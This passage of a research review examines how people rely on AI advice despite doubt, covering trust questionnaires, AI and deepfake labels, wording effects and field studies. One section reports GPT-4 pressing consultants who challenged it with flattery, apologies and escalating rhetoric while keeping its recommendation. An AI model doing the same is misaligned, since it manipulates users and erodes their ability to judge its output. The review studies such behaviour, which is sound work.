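| | Followed on the final question | Would follow in a real situation (1 to 7) | How often it said wrong things (1 to 7) |
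|---|---|---|---|
| AI, always right before | 90% | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| AI, right half the time | 55% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Human, always right before | 51% | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| Human, right half the time | 45% | 3.8 | 4.0 |

A perfect record raised acceptance of the AI's advice by 35 percentage points but made no clear difference for human advisers. People noticed that the human advisers had been right, rating them as seldom wrong, but gave them less credit for it than they gave the AI. The advisers' arguments may explain this. Even when the assigned answer was true, human advisers made a false statement in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. One human adviser claimed that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. Someone who hears this in support of a correct answer has reason to think the adviser was right by luck.

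This experiment can't show whether people follow a discredited person as readily as a discredited machine, because no adviser in it was wrong every time. It also doesn't test social pressure. The instructions referred only to "an advisor", and about half of the people who talked to a human thought they were talking to an AI, so they had little reason to worry about offending the adviser.

Questionnaire ratings matched people's behavior much better in the fourth experiment than in the first. The group that rated its adviser highest followed it most, the group that rated it lowest followed it least, and the other two groups were similar in both their ratings and how much they followed the advice. The difference between the experiments is probably due to confidence. On the final question, people in the fourth experiment were about 90% confident in their own answer, so they needed some faith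 in the adviser, or a very good argument, to give it up, whereas a student who is 21% confident needs much less reason to change his mind.

### When trust does predict reliance

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked people after every decision, not just at the end, how much they trusted an AI. Sixty graduates answered school science questions, and 20 doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. For each of 30 cases, participants decided alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence level, decided again, learned the right answer, and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. They earned 10 cents for every correct final decision.

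The simulated AI was right in 71% of cases, or 64% in a version that overstated its confidence. The researchers looked only at cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, and compared how often people switched answers with their trust ratings from the previous case. People gave each rating before deciding whether to switch, so they couldn't have adjusted it to fit that decision.

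Higher trust correlated with more switching, with coefficients between 0.80 and 0.95 in the three versions of the experiment. When doctors' trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% otherwise.

These correlations describe averages, so they can be high even when some people follow an AI they distrust. Srinivasan and Thomason grouped all the decisions by trust rating and correlated the ratings with the switch rate at each one. In an invented example, people make 100 decisions at each of three trust ratings. They switch in 30 of the decisions at a rating of 2 out of 10, in 50 at a rating of 5, and in 70 at a rating of 8. The three switch rates lie on a straight line, so their correlation with trust is 1, even though 30 of the switches came from people who rated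 their trust at 2. Across the 300 separate decisions, the correlation between trust and switching is only 0.33.

The doctors' figures show the same thing. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of correct diagnoses, which implies that they accepted the other 32%, even though these contradicted their own first opinion.

Even when trust and reliance are moderately correlated across individuals, many people can distrust an AI and still rely on it. If both traits follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.4, 37% of people with below-average trust will rely on the AI more than the average person does. With no correlation, that figure would be 50%. Trust is useful for predicting how two large groups will differ, but using it to predict which distrustful users will follow a suggestion would often give the wrong answer.

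A doctor who distrusted the AI in general may still have found a particular diagnosis convincing, much as the students did with the answer to their fifth question, so accepting it didn't necessarily go against her judgement. She could see how confident the AI was in each case. In the version that doctors used, these figures were accurate, so a diagnosis marked 90% had a 90% chance of being right, however many earlier ones had been wrong.

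Srinivasan and Thomason also tested whether people with low trust would respond to reasons. When someone's trust fell below 5, the AI added a few sentences supporting its answer. People then rejected its correct answers less often, and the combined rate of rejecting correct answers and accepting wrong ones also fell. A ten-second message saying that the AI was thinking had no such benefit. The distrustful users were apparently still willing to weigh the AI's reasons.

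### Why questionnaires and choices disagree

According to Jones and colleagues, trust is only one of the things that affect reliance. Raees and Papangelis add that trust is a broad impression of a system, whereas people decide case by case whether to rely on it. A general trust rating averages over every subject a user might ask about, so it can't show that he thinks a chatbot is hopeless at physics but would still answer questions about balloons better than he could.

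Trust ratings also don't measure users' confidence in themselves. Two people may both rate an adviser 3 out of 7, but the one who knows nothing about the question will follow its advice more often. Jones and colleagues found that less confident people were easier to persuade in all four experiments, but no item in their questionnaire about the adviser could measure that confidence.

Raees and Papangelis point out that people may trust a system because it agrees with them. Someone whose chatbot usually gives the answer he already had may rate it highly even if he has never changed a decision because of it. His agreement rate would be high, but his switch rate could be zero. Agreement can't explain what happened on the last question of the quiz, because the adviser always disagreed.

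Whether people would use an AI adviser also depends on the task. Park and colleagues showed 121 people three AI advisers that replied to everyday moral dilemmas, then asked which one they would use for new tasks. Participants chose none of them 12% of the time when the task was to give advice, and 38% of the time when the adviser would act on their behalf. The advisers were the same, so a single trust score for each could not have predicted both figures. The choices were hypothetical, but they suggest a problem with the question that Jones and colleagues used. A student who is asked whether he would follow the adviser "in a real situation" may think of his health or his savings, and could reasonably answer no even if he had accepted its answer about a canoe in a swimming pool.

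Users who can check a claim need less trust to accept it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people could look at the evidence behind an AI's verdict on a claim. They regularly used it to test the verdict, whether the AI was right or wrong, certain or unsure. When the AI also explained its verdict in words, they looked at the evidence less often, but went back to it when the explanation seemed weak. Someone who accepts a verdict after reading the evidence may have no opinion of the AI, so a questionnaire about trust would not show why they accepted it.

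Most laboratory studies of reliance on AI are also a poor source of evidence about doubt because researchers mainly want to know whether people accept good advice and reject bad advice. Many of the studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis therefore report how often people who start with a wrong answer switch to the AI's right one, and how often people who start with a right answer keep it when the AI is wrong. These rates depend on whether the advice was correct and don't measure whether the person believed it. A doctor who accepts an AI's correct diagnosis while thinking it wrong would count as relying on the AI appropriately.

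## Effects of source labels, warnings and wording

The students in the quiz learned about their adviser by watching it get questions wrong. Outside the laboratory, people often have only a label to go on, such as a line under a post saying that an AI wrote it, or a notice that a video is a deepfake (a realistic fake made with AI). To measure a label's effect, researchers show everyone the same message and vary only what they say about its source. The last quiz experiment, which compared AI advisers with human ones, couldn't isolate this effect because the AI's arguments were also more accurate. Researchers can also study wording by keeping the recommendation the same and changing its tone or detail.

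### One message with three labels

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested labels on 1,601 Americans in the summer of 2024. Each participant read a message supporting one of four policies, on subjects such as importing medicines and paying college athletes, and rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading. Some were told that an "expert AI model trained in U.S. policy" had generated the message, others that a human policy expert had written it, and the rest were told nothing about the author. According to the 2025 preprint, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write every message, arguing from evidence and expert endorsements, and then corrected its factual errors by hand.

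Most people believed the label they saw (95% with the AI label and 89% with the human one). Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average, whatever the label. Final support was 1.0 point lower with the AI label than with the human one (margin of error from 2.9 points lower to 0.8 higher). The AI label and no label differed by 0.1 points (margin of error from 1.7 lower to 2.0 higher). Ratings of the message's accuracy and intentions to share it didn't differ significantly either.

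The paper's title is slightly stronger than these figures. An AI label could still cost a message nearly a fifth of its effect compared with no label, or three-tenths compared with a human expert's name. When the researchers left out people who hadn't believed their label, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.8 points, just short of statistical significance. (More people had rejected the human label than the AI one, so the remaining groups may have differed in other ways.)

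The comparison with the no-label group may also understate the effect of learning that an AI wrote something, because 31% of that group already thought the author was an AI. If the label reduced persuasion by 3 points among people who hadn't suspected an AI, the two groups would differ by only about 2 points.

This experiment provides little evidence about doubt, because the label called the AI an expert and people found the message about as accurate with the label as without it. The label changed who they thought had written the text, but apparently not their confidence in its contents, so we can't tell whether a source they distrusted would have been as persuasive. The experiment also didn't measure acceptance, since being willing to share a message about importing medicines isn't the same as doing what it recommends.

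### Labels on conversations and pictures

Labels can matter just as little in conversation. Gallegos and colleagues cite work by Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in which an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories and the reduction did not differ significantly between labels.

Other studies have found that labels matter. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes an experiment in which 554 people discussed conspiracy theories about COVID-19 with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell more when they thought they were talking to a human. The review also describes corrections of health misinformation that were less persuasive when labeled "AI-written", although strong arguments partly offset this. The policy messages contained a lot of evidence, so a label may matter more when a message gives readers less to judge for themselves.

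Labels had a clearer effect for pictures. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed people social media posts with AI-generated images. Labels lowered belief in the image's implied claim by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in another, and lowered people's stated likelihood of sharing the post by 0.15 and 0.11.

The label seems to change belief more than behaviour, but the evidence is thin. In the first experiment, the uncertainty ranges for the effects on belief (0.12 to 0.29) and sharing (0.07 to 0.24) overlap so much that the two effects could be equal. Participants also only said what they would share, rather than actually sharing anything. And people may share a picture they don't believe simply because they find it funny.

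### Confessions that people know are fake

A deepfake warning is much more damaging than an AI label, because it tells people that the material is fabricated. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made their own deepfakes for three preregistered experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. ("Preregistered" means that they published their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data.)

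In the first two experiments, a secretly filmed video showed a fictional local official, John Carter, apparently admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. Some participants first read a warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise covered the incriminating words. Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), with 0 labelled "impossible to say".

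Someone who knows that the confession is fake and has no other evidence should choose 0. In the first experiment, people who had read the warning gave an average rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group. The second experiment added a group who saw the deepfake without a warning. Their average was 2.14, compared with 0.62 for people who were warned and −0.29 for the control group, so the warning removed about 60% of the video's effect.

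These averages include people who didn't believe the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at those who agreed that the video was a deepfake, and read their reasons for judging the person in it guilty or not. In the third experiment, the video showed a fictional vegan influencer confessing that someone had seen her eating a burger.

| Experiment | Saw a warning and said the video was fake | Of these, relied on it to judge the person guilty | Comparison |
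|---|---|---|---|
| 1: bribe | 52 | 28 (54%) | 12% of people who couldn't hear the confession |
| 2: bribe | 47 | 21 (45%) | 10% of people who couldn't hear the confession |
| 3: burger | 30 | 15 (50%) | 83% of people who saw a real video without a warning |

(In the second experiment, the 47 include people who had read only a general reminder that deepfakes exist.)

So about half of the people who called the video fake still used it as evidence. Some of them may not have been sure it was fake, because the analysis grouped "maybe yes" with "probably" and "definitely". A person can consistently think that the video is maybe fake and that the man in it is maybe guilty. In the terms used earlier, that person doubts the material but doesn't know it is fabricated.

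Another difference was that the control group never learned that anyone had accused Carter of taking a bribe. Hearing an accusation may make people suspicious even if they ignore the evidence for it. A control group that read a sentence about an unproven allegation would have shown how much the fake footage itself added.

Clark and Lewandowsky say they can't rule out another explanation, which is that Carter and his scandal were fictional to begin with. In defence of using fictional scenarios, they point out that few people would call a film character innocent just because the film is made up. But this also suggests that someone could call the video fake and Carter guilty by answering as if the events in the story had really happened. The participants' written reasons gave no sign of this confusion.

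In the second experiment, the general reminder didn't make people more likely to think the video was fake, but it lowered the average guilt rating from 2.14 to 0.73, almost as much as the specific warning did. It also lowered the rating for a real video of the confession from 2.18 to 1.49. People apparently became more cautious about judging Carter without changing their stated opinion of the video, so asking them only whether they thought it was fake would have missed most of the reminder's effect.

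### Why false information keeps its influence

The continued influence effect is the finding that false information often keeps affecting people's judgements after they have received a clear and credible correction. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) describes a common explanation, in which people build a mental account of an event that connects its causes and effects. A correction removes one of these connections and leaves an uncomfortable gap, so people keep using the old information for lack of anything better.

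For example, an office worker hears that a burst pipe flooded the storeroom, and later that the storeroom has no pipes. When someone asks her a week later why the carpet is wet, she may still mention the pipe, because nobody has given her another cause. If this explanation is right, telling her that a blocked gutter caused the flood should make her less likely to mention the pipe.

The theory fits the bribery video only loosely. Participants read the warning before they saw the confession, so they had no earlier account to repair, and Carter's guilt didn't explain anything that had puzzled them. The theory fits the experiments by Spearing and colleagues better, because those involved an unsolved crime.

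In each of two experiments, 1,250 people in the UK read about a hit-and-run accident. Most of them then watched a deepfake in which a woman claimed to have seen a local politician driving the car. A warning that the video was a suspected deepfake, and so probably false, lowered their ratings of the politician's guilt and of the video's reliability. But people who had read the warning still rated him guiltier than people who had seen no video did.

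Spearing and colleagues also tried to make people doubt the witness. In the first experiment, they gave her either a British or an Indian accent, because earlier research suggested that British listeners would find a foreign accent less credible. Participants instead thought the politician guiltier when the witness had an Indian accent, perhaps because they were better at noticing flaws in an artificial British one.

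In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness as either a respected local doctor or a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The bad reputation lowered the guilt ratings. Judging from the published test statistics, the warning alone reduced the video's effect by roughly 30%, and the bad reputation alone by nearly 40%, compared with a respected witness and no warning. Together they reduced it by about half, less than the 70% or so expected if the two reductions had simply added up.

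By the same calculation, the witness's reputation still made a clear difference to people who had read the warning. This is odd if they thought the video was fake, because then she never made the accusation, and her honesty would be irrelevant. Some of them presumably thought the video might be real, since they had been warned only that its content was likely to be false.

### Judging guilt and following a suggestion

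A person who judges Carter guilty because of a fake confession doubts the evidence but believes the claim, so he isn't acting despite doubt and belongs in the top row of the earlier table. The deepfakes changed people's beliefs without giving them a good reason.

Nobody in the deepfake videos recommended anything to the viewer, and judging a fictional official guilty had no consequences for participants. In the first experiment, Clark and Lewandowsky also asked whether Carter was suitable for public office. People who had seen the video after a warning thought him less suitable than the control group did. Judging his suitability is closer to making a decision, but it is still an opinion. To measure acceptance, the researchers could have included someone in the video calling for Carter's resignation, then given viewers a petition to sign. A signature would count as acceptance despite disbelief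 only if the signer thought Carter was probably innocent.

A warning may also have less effect on an action than on a judgement of guilt. Suppose a shopper knows that a chatbot invented a clinical trial to support a £1 supplement. He should disregard the trial, but he may still think the supplement has a 15% chance of working. If it is worth buying at any chance above 10%, he has reason to buy it. It would be a mistake to count his purchase as continued influence from the trial, because he isn't relying on it.

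### Detail and expressed confidence

The wording of an AI's suggestion can change people's beliefs without any information about its source. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, asked 304 Americans to judge 24 statements each, half factual claims and half opinions. Participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how likely a claim was to be true or how much they agreed with an opinion. They then read a short AI response and rated the statement again.

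Some responses gave one fact and one source, while others gave several of each, along with statistics. The researchers also made the tone hesitant ("I'm not sure"), neutral or emphatic ("undoubtedly") without changing the content.

Participants' slider answers were scored in two ways. A belief switch means the slider crossed the midpoint. A belief shift is the number of points it moved towards the AI's side. If the AI argues that a claim is true and someone moves the slider from 20 to 45, the shift is 25 points, but there is no switch. The table shows the average shift for each tone and how much participants felt the AI had influenced them.

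| Tone | Shift towards the AI (points) | Felt influence (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 10.6 | 57 |
| Neutral | 15.6 | 63 |
| Emphatic | 13.2 | 62 |

More detail added an estimated 3.7 points to the shift and more than doubled the odds of a switch. A neutral tone also more than doubled those odds compared with a hesitant one. An emphatic tone didn't significantly raise them, and Wu and colleagues conclude that overconfidence discourages people from changing sides. But they compared each of the other tones only with the hesitant one, so the evidence that emphatic wording backfires is weaker than the evidence that hesitant wording is less persuasive.

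The experiment doesn't show how wording affects people who doubt an AI. Before it began, 94% of participants reported at least moderate trust in AI, and the AI's answers to the factual questions were always correct. The researchers didn't measure trust again, and the participants' only task was to judge statements. Without a group that answered twice and saw no response, the researchers could compare tones but couldn't tell how much of each shift the AI caused.

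Participants moved away from the AI's position in 19% of cases, but many of these moves reflected confusion rather than distrust. In about 10% of cases, participants misunderstood which side the AI was on. When the researchers went by what participants thought the AI had said, the share of moves away fell to 12%.

Small shifts in belief could still affect whether people accept a suggestion. For example, a hesitant answer might leave someone thinking that a supplement has an 8% chance of working, while a neutral answer raises this to 12%. He disbelieves the claim either way, so researchers who count switches between belief and disbelief would record no change. But if the supplement is worth buying at any chance above 10%, the neutral wording gives him a reason to buy it even though he still disbelieves the claim.

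More detail doesn't necessarily lead to more action, though, as the petition experiments showed.

### An assistant that argues with the experts

*Personalized to Persuade* measured trust, belief and a decision in the same people. Its 407 British participants read about Harborview, a fictional city that planned to build flood barriers. Experts had listed the project's risks and recommended setting money aside for them, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve the recommended budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100.

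The participants then talked to an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It encouraged participants to reconsider the budget but didn't recommend a decision. Everyone got the same counterarguments. With one group, the assistant was warm, using greetings, praise and emojis. With another, it tailored its explanations to each person's work, studies or hobbies, so a nurse might get an analogy from nursing. A third group got both treatments and a fourth got neither. Participants then decided again.

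| Assistant | Fall in confidence in the experts (points) | Trust in its honesty and impartiality (1 to 7) | Changed from approving to rejecting, among initial approvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither warm nor tailored | 11.5 | 5.1 | 60% |
| Tailored | 4.4 | 4.8 | 54% |
| Warm | 4.0 | 4.9 | 58% |
| Warm and tailored | 8.2 | 4.8 | 56% |

Warmth alone and tailoring alone each made the assistant less persuasive. Praise and personal references may have made it seem too eager to persuade, although the experiment didn't test this. The differences in trust and decisions were too small to distinguish from chance. Across the groups, 38% to 44% of people switched from approving the budget to rejecting it. These percentages are based on everyone in each group, including people who had rejected the budget from the start.

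All 407 participants talked to an assistant that criticised the experts, so there was no control group without AI. Some people would probably have changed their decision just because the researchers asked them again, but this can't easily explain why 57% of the 291 who first approved the budget changed to rejecting it, while only 9% of the 116 who first rejected it changed to approving it. The assistant probably caused much of the change, but the experiment can't show how much. Participants also had nothing to lose by changing their minds, because the city was imaginary.

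After the conversation, two-thirds of participants rejected the experts' budget, even though average confidence in the experts was still 60 out of 100. They may still have been acting on their beliefs, since someone can respect the experts' work and prefer to spend the money on schools. Confidence may also have fallen much more among the people who switched than it did on average. If nobody else's confidence had changed, theirs would have fallen by about 17 points.

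*Personalized to Persuade* treats confidence and decisions as responding to different things, because warmth and tailoring affected confidence and had no detectable effect on decisions. But each group had only about 70 people who had first approved the budget, so the experiment could easily have missed a 15-percentage-point difference in switch rates. The neutral assistant, which lowered confidence in the experts most, also had the highest switch rate. These figures are compatible with people's decisions following their beliefs.

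A comparison between individuals comes closer to showing acceptance despite distrust. People who said they knew more about AI rated the assistant as less honest and impartial, but were more likely to reject the budget. They may have used its arguments even though they trusted it less, or overestimated their ability to judge them. Knowledge of AI was not randomly assigned, so something else about these people could explain both findings.

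### Whether source cues change choices

Source cues affected people's responses in several of these experiments. Deepfake warnings removed a large part of a video's effect, a witness's reputation changed how guilty people thought the politician was, and four wrong answers in a row made students less willing to follow an adviser. The policy messages, however, were about equally persuasive with all three labels, which suggests that people were responding to their content.

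People may respond to a cue when it tells them something about whether the content is true. Learning that a witness has been convicted of fraud or that a video is fabricated does this, but learning that an AI wrote a well-argued message may not, especially if the label calls the AI an expert.

In the quiz experiments, an adviser's good record seemed to help its full conversations about as much as its one-line hints, so the results don't clearly support the idea that cues matter less when people have arguments to judge for themselves.

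Another possibility is that cues change what people say more than what they do. People who think they ought to be sceptical of AI may give its message a low rating and then follow it anyway. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with almost 54,000 people. AI was less effective than humans at changing what people intended to do, but no less effective at changing what they did. This fits that possibility, although the AI and the humans may have sent different messages in many of the experiments, and different experiments may have measured intentions and behaviour.

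Clark and Lewandowsky cite a study by Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2024) in which disclosing the source of a language model's moral advice had no significant effect on how far people followed it. This finding concerns acceptance, but it doesn't show why people followed the advice. The content may have convinced them, or their doubts about AI may not have affected their choices.

To tell the readings apart, researchers would need to use a label that clearly lowers trust, then record both belief and a choice with real costs from the same people. The price matters because a drop in belief doesn't always justify a different choice. Suppose a label lowers someone's estimate of the chance that a £1 supplement works from 60% to 40%, and the supplement is worth buying at any chance above 10%. They should buy it either way. The label would appear to change only what they said, even though they were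 acting sensibly on their beliefs.

Asking for the most he would pay for the supplement, and holding him to his answer, would reveal more. If he values better sleep at £10, a 60% chance of it is worth £6 to him and a 40% chance is worth £4. Suppose the label makes him trust the chatbot less. If he still gives the supplement a 60% chance of working and would still pay £6, his belief rests on the content of the advice rather than on trust in the chatbot. If he now says 40% but would still pay £6, the label has changed only what he says. If he says 40% and would pay only £4, neither explanation fits, because the label has changed his belief and he has acted on it.

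## Evidence from real use

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the question and what the AI would argue for. People who consult an AI about their own work or health decide what to ask, and their choices matter more to them because the consequences affect them. But researchers usually see only part of what happened, such as what people typed to a chatbot or what they later said they had done.

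### Consultants who questioned GPT-4

Researchers from MIT, Harvard and the University of Warwick recorded how Boston Consulting Group consultants used OpenAI's GPT-4 on a business case in which they had to compare a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, an article from MIT's business school, describes 72 consultants who tried to check the model's output. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports that the study had 244 consultants. If the 72 were among the 244, about 30% challenged the model in the chat. The others may have accepted its answer unchecked or checked it some other way.

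The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the rhetoric in GPT-4's replies. When consultants asked for a justification or pushed back, GPT-4 first added statistics and other information to support its original recommendation. When they pushed further, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept the same conclusion. If they still persisted, it used a wider mix of arguments, claims to credibility and friendly "we" language. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

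The name doesn't quite fit some of these replies. A consultant who types "why this brand?" has asked for reasons, so a reply full of figures answers the question, even if it also argues for the brand. Replies that admitted an error and kept the recommendation are more suspicious, though the recommendation could still be right if the error was small. Walsh writes that the model pushed its suggestions even when they were wrong, but Downes, in a short commentary on the study, isn't sure that the case has a correct answer. Downes also points out that the model dates from 2023.

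The consultants also chose how hard to push. The model's defence was stronger when they pushed harder, but this may be partly because those conversations were longer, and a model that has answered five challenges has had more chances to use each technique.

The consultants' doubt is inferred from their prompts. Someone who asks GPT-4 to justify a figure may think it is wrong, but careful analysts also check figures they believe. Walsh does not report how many consultants ended up recommending the brand that GPT-4 had proposed, so his account is evidence about the model's rhetoric but not about whether consultants accepted its suggestions. Steven Randazzo, one of the researchers, says that the human "is persuaded — or just simply beaten down enough — to accept the output". A consultant who is only beaten down submits the recommendation but still doubts it. To distinguish this from persuasion,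 the researchers would have needed each consultant's final recommendation and private opinion of it.

### Persuasive techniques nobody asked for

GPT-4 was responding to a challenge, whereas *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) looked for persuasive techniques in everyday conversations, where the user only wants information or advice. The researchers took 40 Reddit posts on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of things, and turned each into a question. They simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. AI also wrote the user's side, in 15 styles ranging from argumentative to emotional.

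Another AI model searched the replies for 40 techniques. When the chatbots had no instruction to persuade, 7,654 of their 7,657 replies contained at least one, compared with 63% of 372 popular human comments on the same Reddit posts.

These figures are less alarming than they sound, because the list of 40 techniques is so broad that it would be hard to write a helpful answer without using any of them. The most common, "logical appeal", appeared in 69% of the chatbots' replies and in 82% of those that explained something in simple terms. Encouragement also counted as a technique, and appeared in 53% of replies about mental health.

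Length may also explain much of the gap in apparent persuasiveness between chatbots and people. If every sentence had a 20% chance of containing a technique, whoever wrote it, a person's five-sentence comment would contain at least one 67% of the time, and a chatbot's 30-sentence reply would 99.9% of the time.

Chatbots invited users to reflect in about 21% of ordinary replies, but in 4% of replies when told to persuade. That instruction also raised the share of replies containing logical appeals to 77%.

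Poungpeth and colleagues point out that finding a technique in a message doesn't show that the message persuades. Their users were simulated, so the study recorded no real doubt or acceptance. Transcripts of real users would also largely miss private beliefs and later decisions.

### Advice about people's own problems

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked people what they had done after talking to an AI. In July 2025, the researchers, most of them from the UK's AI Security Institute, recruited 2,302 people who were broadly representative of the UK population. Each participant chose to answer questions about their health, career or relationships. The researchers then randomly assigned about eight in nine of them to discuss a personal problem with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The rest formed a control group and talked to it about a hobby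 or interest.

About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. GPT-4o also tended to offer the control group suggestions about hobbies, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed them.

Neither figure shows how many people did something because of the AI, since some of them would have done the same without it, like many of the quiz takers who followed Claude. Comparing them with the control group doesn't give that number, because its members got different advice about different things. To measure it, the researchers would have needed a group of people with the same problems who got no advice.

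A fairer comparison is between two versions of the AI that both discussed personal problems, one with participants' personal details and one without. Participants reported following the advice 77.7% of the time with the details and 73.6% without. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so the details probably made a small difference, perhaps because the advice suited people better.

Most participants had little reason to doubt the AI's advice. The researchers used another model to screen GPT-4o's replies and replace any it flagged as harmful. They estimated that only 0.09% of replies would have contained potentially harmful advice. They also told participants to treat the advice with caution, but a general warning doesn't show that anyone doubted a particular suggestion.

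This study did record something close to doubt. Right after the conversation, participants rated their confidence in the advice and their intention to follow it. The researchers could use these ratings to count the people who had little confidence in the advice but later said they had followed it, though they don't report that number. They report that people who intended to follow the advice were much more likely to say they had, which suggests that few people followed advice they hadn't at first intended to follow. But people can intend to act on advice they doubt, as the man with the supplement did.

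The researchers combined the number of messages, questions and objections from each user into one score, which had no clear link with whether the user followed the chatbot's advice. Objections alone might have been more informative. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the consultants who questioned GPT-4 most were the least likely to use its answer.

### Serious problems and high stakes

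Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice. The rate was also above 60% for advice that AI raters classed as high-stakes because it was consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users don't adjust their reliance to the possible consequences.

That may be true, but equal rates of following don't prove it. The break-even probability depends on the ratio of the possible gain to the possible loss, so it stays the same if both are ten times larger. People with serious problems may have had more to lose from bad advice and more to gain from good advice. The researchers didn't randomly assign the stakes, and most participants brought fairly low-stakes problems.

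### When people report their own compliance

Nobody checked whether participants had done what they said. Luettgau and colleagues warn that people may misremember or want to give a good impression. Participants had also told the same researchers two or three weeks earlier whether they intended to follow the advice, and some may have wanted to appear consistent. The word "followed" is also loose, because a 20-minute conversation can contain ten suggestions and someone who tried one could reasonably say yes.

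A modest amount of false reporting could change the headline figure considerably. If 60% of people followed the advice and four in ten of the others falsely said they had, the researchers would record 76%, almost exactly what they found.

The gap between the two groups is harder to explain by false reporting. If non-followers in both groups wrongly said yes at the same rate, the gap would shrink, because the control group had more non-followers. If four in ten did so, the recorded gap of 16 percentage points would correspond to a true gap of about 27. False reporting could have created the gap only if people were more willing to claim they had followed advice about a personal problem than a tip about a hobby. This is possible, since ignoring advice about one's health is more embarrassing than not trying a new board game.

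Studies of doubt need to know what people believed when they acted, as well as what they did. Someone who followed advice they doubted and found that it worked may later remember having believed it. The confidence ratings from the first session avoid this problem because participants gave them before they knew the result. But the ratings can't show what participants thought when they acted, perhaps a week later and after asking a friend.

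Following advice about a problem brought no more lasting benefit than following tips about hobbies. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than the control group, who had discussed hobbies, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. In both groups, people who said they had followed the advice had improved more than those who hadn't. People who are ready to change something may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better, or people who say yes to one question may answer the next more positively. Every participant talked to an AI, so the study doesn't show whether either conversation was better than none.

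### Drivers and a forecast they didn't fully trust

An older field study measured trust every day and came closer to observing what people did. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) gave a planning tool to 51 drivers for services such as Uber and DoorDash in four American cities. The tool estimated their earnings for each hour of the week and recommended when to work. The study is only loosely comparable with studies of chatbots, because the tool used averages of past earnings and the researchers deliberately didn't stress that it involved AI.

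The researchers divided the drivers among four displays. One showed average earnings for the week, and another showed them for each day. The third gave a range from a bad week to a good one. The fourth gave the same range with more cautious wording, describing what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average instead of what "you" would earn. The table shows the estimated levels of trust and reliance for days when drivers' earnings disappointed them.

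| Display | Trust (1 to 5) | Reliance (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly average | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| Daily average | 3.08 | 0.60 |
| Range | 3.52 | 0.50 |
| Range, cautious wording | 2.77 | 0.59 |

Drivers who saw the daily average or the cautious range had lower trust but higher reliance than those who saw the weekly average. The differences in trust were small enough to be due to chance. The differences in reliance were barely statistically significant (p-values of 0.037 and 0.041), which is weak evidence with about 13 drivers per display and six pairs of displays to compare. Only the two ranges showed drivers how uncertain the estimates were, so displaying uncertainty can't explain the result for the daily average.

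"Reliance" here also refers to whether drivers kept consulting the tool, not whether they did what it recommended. A driver scored 1 if he planned to use the tool at least as much the next day and then completed the next day's survey. A driver who ignored the recommended schedule but filled in the surveys, which paid $2 each plus a $20 bonus for finishing, could score 1 every day, while one who worked exactly the recommended hours but forgot a survey would score 0.

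Dropout could also have produced the pattern. If distrustful drivers stopped using the weekly display but kept using the cautious one, the cautious display would have lower average trust and more continued use. Chen and colleagues consider this possible, but note that trust was already lower with the daily and cautious displays on the first day, before many drivers had left.

The drivers' daily answers are more useful than the comparison of displays. Among drivers with the same view of the tool's accuracy, an extra point of trust went with a rise of only 0.03 in reliance, which could easily be chance. Drivers who felt they had earned at least as much as the tool predicted scored 0.21 higher on reliance. In the laboratory study by Srinivasan and Thomason, by contrast, people's trust was closely related to how often they switched to the AI's answer. The drivers may have had less need to trust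 the tool because reading a forecast takes a minute and the driving platforms tell them little about what they will earn, so even a poor forecast can be worth reading.

The study recorded drivers' doubt about the tool every day, but its evidence on whether they followed the recommendations comes mainly from what seven of them recalled in interviews. Five said they had changed their hours at some point because of the tool, and four described keeping to their own schedule. One of those four lost trust in the tool because its lowest estimates seemed too low to believe.

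### Repeated advice from a chatbot

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to an AI about relationships on five consecutive days. The AI had a summary of earlier conversations for one group, a summary of answers to a long questionnaire for another, and neither for a third. Repeated use changed how competent, useful and close the AI seemed more than personal information did.

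People who use a chatbot every day may still reject some of its suggestions. The paper cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues (2026), who varied how well an AI justified its moral advice and found that people rarely adopted poorly justified advice.

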